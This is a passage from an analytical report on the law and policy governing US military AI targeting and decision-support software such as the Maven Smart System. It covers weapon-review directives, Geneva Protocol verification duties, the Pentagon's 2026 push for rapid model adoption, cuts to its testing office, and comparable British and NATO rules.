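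Whether the directive covers the Maven Smart System (MSS) therefore depends on what counts as part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment, services and people it needs to work on its own. A lawyer could argue that software that finds a tank and sends a message to a HIMARS launcher is related equipment. The narrower reading, which excludes MSS, seems more natural because a HIMARS can fire without MSS, and MSS also handles supplies and budgets.

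Even on the broad reading, MSS would avoid the directive's strictest safeguard, review and approval by senior Pentagon leaders before development. That requirement applies only to autonomous weapons (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions in the Annual US*). But the broad reading would subject MSS to the rules for both classes, including realistic testing and a design that leaves room for human judgement.

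The directive sets no minimum time for that judgement. An operator who approves each target in one second is still selecting the targets, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous. If the software sent the order to fire without waiting for approval, the weapon would become autonomous and normally need senior review, even if its error rate stayed the same.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons and expected duration. The section does not limit waivers, and the reports do not cover decision-support software that falls outside the directive, because that software needs no waiver.

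### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict applies whether or not software counts as part of a weapon. The main duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions to keep civilian harm low, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Article 52 requires them to presume that a school is not in military use if there is doubt.

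The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also told commanders, in its *Law of War Manual*, to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Britain declared when it ratified the protocol that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

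None of these texts gives a percentage for how certain an attacker has to be. The duty applies to each attack, so a force can't meet it just by showing that 99 percent of its nominations are correct.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how this law can work when the mistake is in a database. American aircraft in NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia hit the embassy and killed three people after the CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of an arms agency. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but American databases still listed its old address, so checking them did not reveal the error.

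After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information on targets. But it recommended no criminal investigation, because the aircrew had received the wrong target and the senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims.

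The strike on the school in Minab closely resembles this case. A state may breach its duty to verify a target even if no individual committed a war crime, because criminal liability generally depends on what a person knew or intended. It's also harder to show that any one person knew enough to be liable when many people and programs handle a record.

### Can a machine do the verifying?

Lawyers disagree about how far a commander may rely on a machine's recommendation. On the more permissive view, the law judges whether a decision was reasonable given the information available, and that information can come from software. If a force has a tool that identifies civilians more reliably than people do, the duty to take precautions might require the force to use it. But reliance is reasonable only if there is evidence that the tool works in the conditions where it is being used, so this view also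 requires testing.

The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that such tools can help but holds that people must make the legal judgements and need enough time to do so. The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued in 2024 that pursuing speed with unregulated decision-support software puts civilians at risk. On this stricter view, a reviewer who cannot see the evidence behind a nomination has not verified it.

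The disagreement is about what "feasible" means when a force chooses its own workload. If a launcher is about to fire, staff may have only two minutes. But if the software makes more nominations than staff can properly check, they are short of time because the force decided to act on so many.

Defenders can reply that commanders always decide how many attacks to launch, and that a slower campaign could also lead to deaths. This argument is strong for strikes on moving launchers but weak for strikes on buildings that have been on a target list for years. Somebody could have found the Minab school's website in minutes at any time before the war.

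Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs a legal review before a force adopts it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires one for any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2022 that this can include decision-support systems, because they shape how a force fights. A narrower reading limits the review to weapons and the ways of using them. The Pentagon also reviews the legality of its weapons, but as a matter of policy rather than treaty obligation. If such a review covered the Maven Smart System, lawyers would have a chance to demand its error rates before the military used it.

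### The case for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats delay as the greater danger. According to War on the Rocks, it requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, meaning those set by Pentagon policy rather than by Congress. The board cannot waive the law of armed conflict or the statutes on operational testing, but it presumably can waive parts of Manual 5000.101.

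Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the reasons in a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted by KJZZ. He called it unacceptable that the department's staffing and committee work took months or years. He said military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that moving too slowly was riskier for national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave exactly as its makers or users intend.

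He had made a similar argument about weapons in November 2025, when he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times. That means accepting a greater chance of buying something flawed to reduce the chance that troops lack what they need in a war.

War on the Rocks criticises the strategy but agrees that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while developers update their models every few months. Waiting can itself cause errors. If an old model gets 10 percent of summaries wrong and its replacement only 5 percent, a one-year delay would lead to about 18,000 additional errors at a headquarters that produces 1,000 summaries a day.

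However, that calculation assumes the new model is better at military tasks. If it is worse by the same amount, adopting it adds errors at the same rate. The headquarters needs to test the model to know whether it is better or worse.

### Objections to the 30-day rule

War on the Rocks argues that the rule could defeat its own purpose, because operators will bypass a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. The Barrier Removal Board also cannot waive a shortage of engineers, computers, usable data or test methods. The department missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not commented on their status.

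In June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which calls for deploying new models within a month. The memorandum also makes assurance, which means ensuring that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars. It calls for standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts, but it does not name an office to carry out assurance or direct funding for it.

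A month can be enough for some serious tests. If three graders each spent an hour on every plan, a pool of six officers could grade 299 plans in under four weeks. But the organisers would need to have the scenarios ready before the model was released, and the result would support only one claim about one kind of task. The 30-day rule can therefore work only with a permanent test staff, and the Pentagon has been cutting the offices that could provide one.

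The Pentagon used to present safeguards as a way to gain speed. Its 2022 plan for responsible AI said the approach helps remove uncertainty and hesitancy and "enables us to move faster". Since January 2026 the term "responsible AI" has had an additional meaning. The new strategy specifies that it means using models free from supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). This added meaning concerns who may restrict a model, not whether its output is correct.

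### Cuts at the testing office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether new weapons work before troops receive them, and it issued Manual 5000.101. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any function that was redundant or that no statute required, and to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year and a more lethal, ready and efficient force, Military Times reported. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of posts in each unit:

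| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (sum of rows) | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 rows account for 89 of the 126 posts. The other 37 may have been in the two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One of them handled policy and emerging technologies, so the office may have lost some of the people best placed to extend its AI manual to language models. The recovery to 45 posts has been uneven. The cyber unit has regained four of the five posts it lost, but the land unit has regained only one of 15.

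The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some removals did not weaken oversight, because the programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. In other cases the office decided oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, compared with two or three before the cuts.

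Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They also worried that the armed services could avoid certain tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for buying new equipment. Military Times reported that, as of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts. GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case of this happening.

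### Unfinished work on responsible AI

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has a separate division for responsible AI, but only three of its ten authorised posts are filled. Three people can't inspect every system, since the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Under the 2022 plan, the armed services and defence agencies do much of the work themselves, with guidance from the division. But 29 of the plan's 64 actions were still incomplete by April 2026, according to a Military Times report on GAO's October findings. That count does not show how important the unfinished actions were.

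The council where these organisations discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of the organisations told GAO they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO found that it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

The six principles that the division promotes come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that they are therefore something the department "has signaled that should be implemented", not a department instruction. The principles encourage monitoring AI in use, but officials on three of the ten projects GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment (KJZZ). For a system like Maven, that could mean nobody had planned to check for the effects of snow or outdated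 records.

The division's place in the Pentagon has also changed. The chief digital and AI officer used to report to the deputy secretary of defense, but since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who also oversaw the replacement of Claude. This change could help if it gets testers involved earlier, but it also makes one official responsible for both rapid adoption and the staff who might advise against it.

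The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by October 22, but GAO had published its report only eight days earlier. Division officials had previously told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured.

### Rules for the intelligence agencies

Congress has imposed more direct duties on the intelligence agencies. Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires their heads to track and evaluate their AI's performance, including its efficacy, safety and lawfulness. Section 6603 calls for testing standards and benchmarks for publicly available models that the agencies use, such as ChatGPT. Toh argues that the effect of these provisions will depend on whether agencies turn words like "efficacy" into concrete specifications. One such specification would limit the share of summaries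 that omit a source's warning.

These sections should apply to NGA Maven, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is an intelligence agency. They apply less clearly to MSS, because a combatant command such as Central Command is not an intelligence agency, even when it uses intelligence to choose targets. An error that starts in NGA Maven could therefore cause harm through MSS, which the sections may not cover.

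National Security Memorandum 25, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2024, came with a more specific framework. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the result. It also barred them from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers. That rule would have applied to the CIA's report written without human involvement. Agencies had to weigh drawbacks against benefits and get an independent review of risky systems, but they had broad powers to waive these safeguards.

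In December 2025, Toh described the fate of Memorandum 25 as uncertain. The later Memorandum 11 differs by giving priority to rapid deployment, but it is unclear whether it formally replaced Memorandum 25. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 505 in January 2025 to govern the agencies' use of AI and does not appear to have publicly withdrawn it. The director can revise that directive without Congress, but sections 6602 and 6603 remain law until Congress changes them.

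### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The House of Representatives passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defence act on July 22, 2026. The bill would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could provide the first regular count of failures in systems like Maven if it covers them and Congress can see the results, but it would miss errors that nobody notices.

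The House bill also includes a framework for bringing new AI models onto the Pentagon's AI platforms faster, which covers security approval and governance, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. The Senate committee's version calls for a department-wide system for using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

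None of this was law in early December 2026. The Senate had failed to open debate on its bill in July, mainly because Democrats objected to the spending level and the war with Iran. Staff began negotiating a compromise in September without a Senate vote (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). By December the talks were nearly finished, and party leaders were considering joining the act to a government funding bill (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in the new Congress and have promised closer oversight of the Pentagon.

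### Suppliers' limits and the Pentagon's tests

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may restrict a model's use. Anthropic insisted on the right to limit the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and on May 1, 2026 it expanded its list of approved frontier suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight. Memorandum 11 then ordered an end to contracts with companies that limit what the department can do with their technology.

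War on the Rocks argues that it is troubling to leave core policy decisions to private companies, which voters did not choose and cannot remove. It also argues that the government's claim to be the sole judge of proper use would be stronger if the government could check the models itself. Instead, the government relies on the suppliers' own benchmarks and now has an incentive to favour suppliers that impose fewer limits.

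A ban on autonomous weapons would do little about errors in decision support, where a person formally approves each target. Testing would address these errors more directly, but more suppliers require more testing. If a new model arrives every 11 days and each test takes 30 days, the Pentagon would have to run about three tests at a time.

### British and NATO rules

*JSP 936*, a mandatory internal directive that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across defence whether or not a weapon is involved, including software that only informs a decision. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for its AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The riskiest projects need approval at a higher level.

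A British equivalent of MSS would therefore fall under these rules whether or not it counted as part of a weapon system. But the directive leaves each project to set its own performance requirements, so it sets no general limit on wrong nominations. The ministry itself enforces the directive, and it does not appear to have published error rates for targeting software.

NATO members agreed on six principles for AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability. In 2022 they set up a review board to turn these principles into practical standards, and their revised 2024 strategy called for a shared network for testing AI. The alliance's version of Maven is accredited for its classified network, but that accreditation concerns security and does not measure how often the system is right.

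Each NATO member also remains legally responsible for its own forces, and members' obligations differ. Most have ratified Additional Protocol I, but the United States and Turkey have not. A British officer in a NATO headquarters therefore has to verify a target nomination under Article 57 of the Protocol, while an American officer reviewing the same nomination works under customary law and Pentagon policy.
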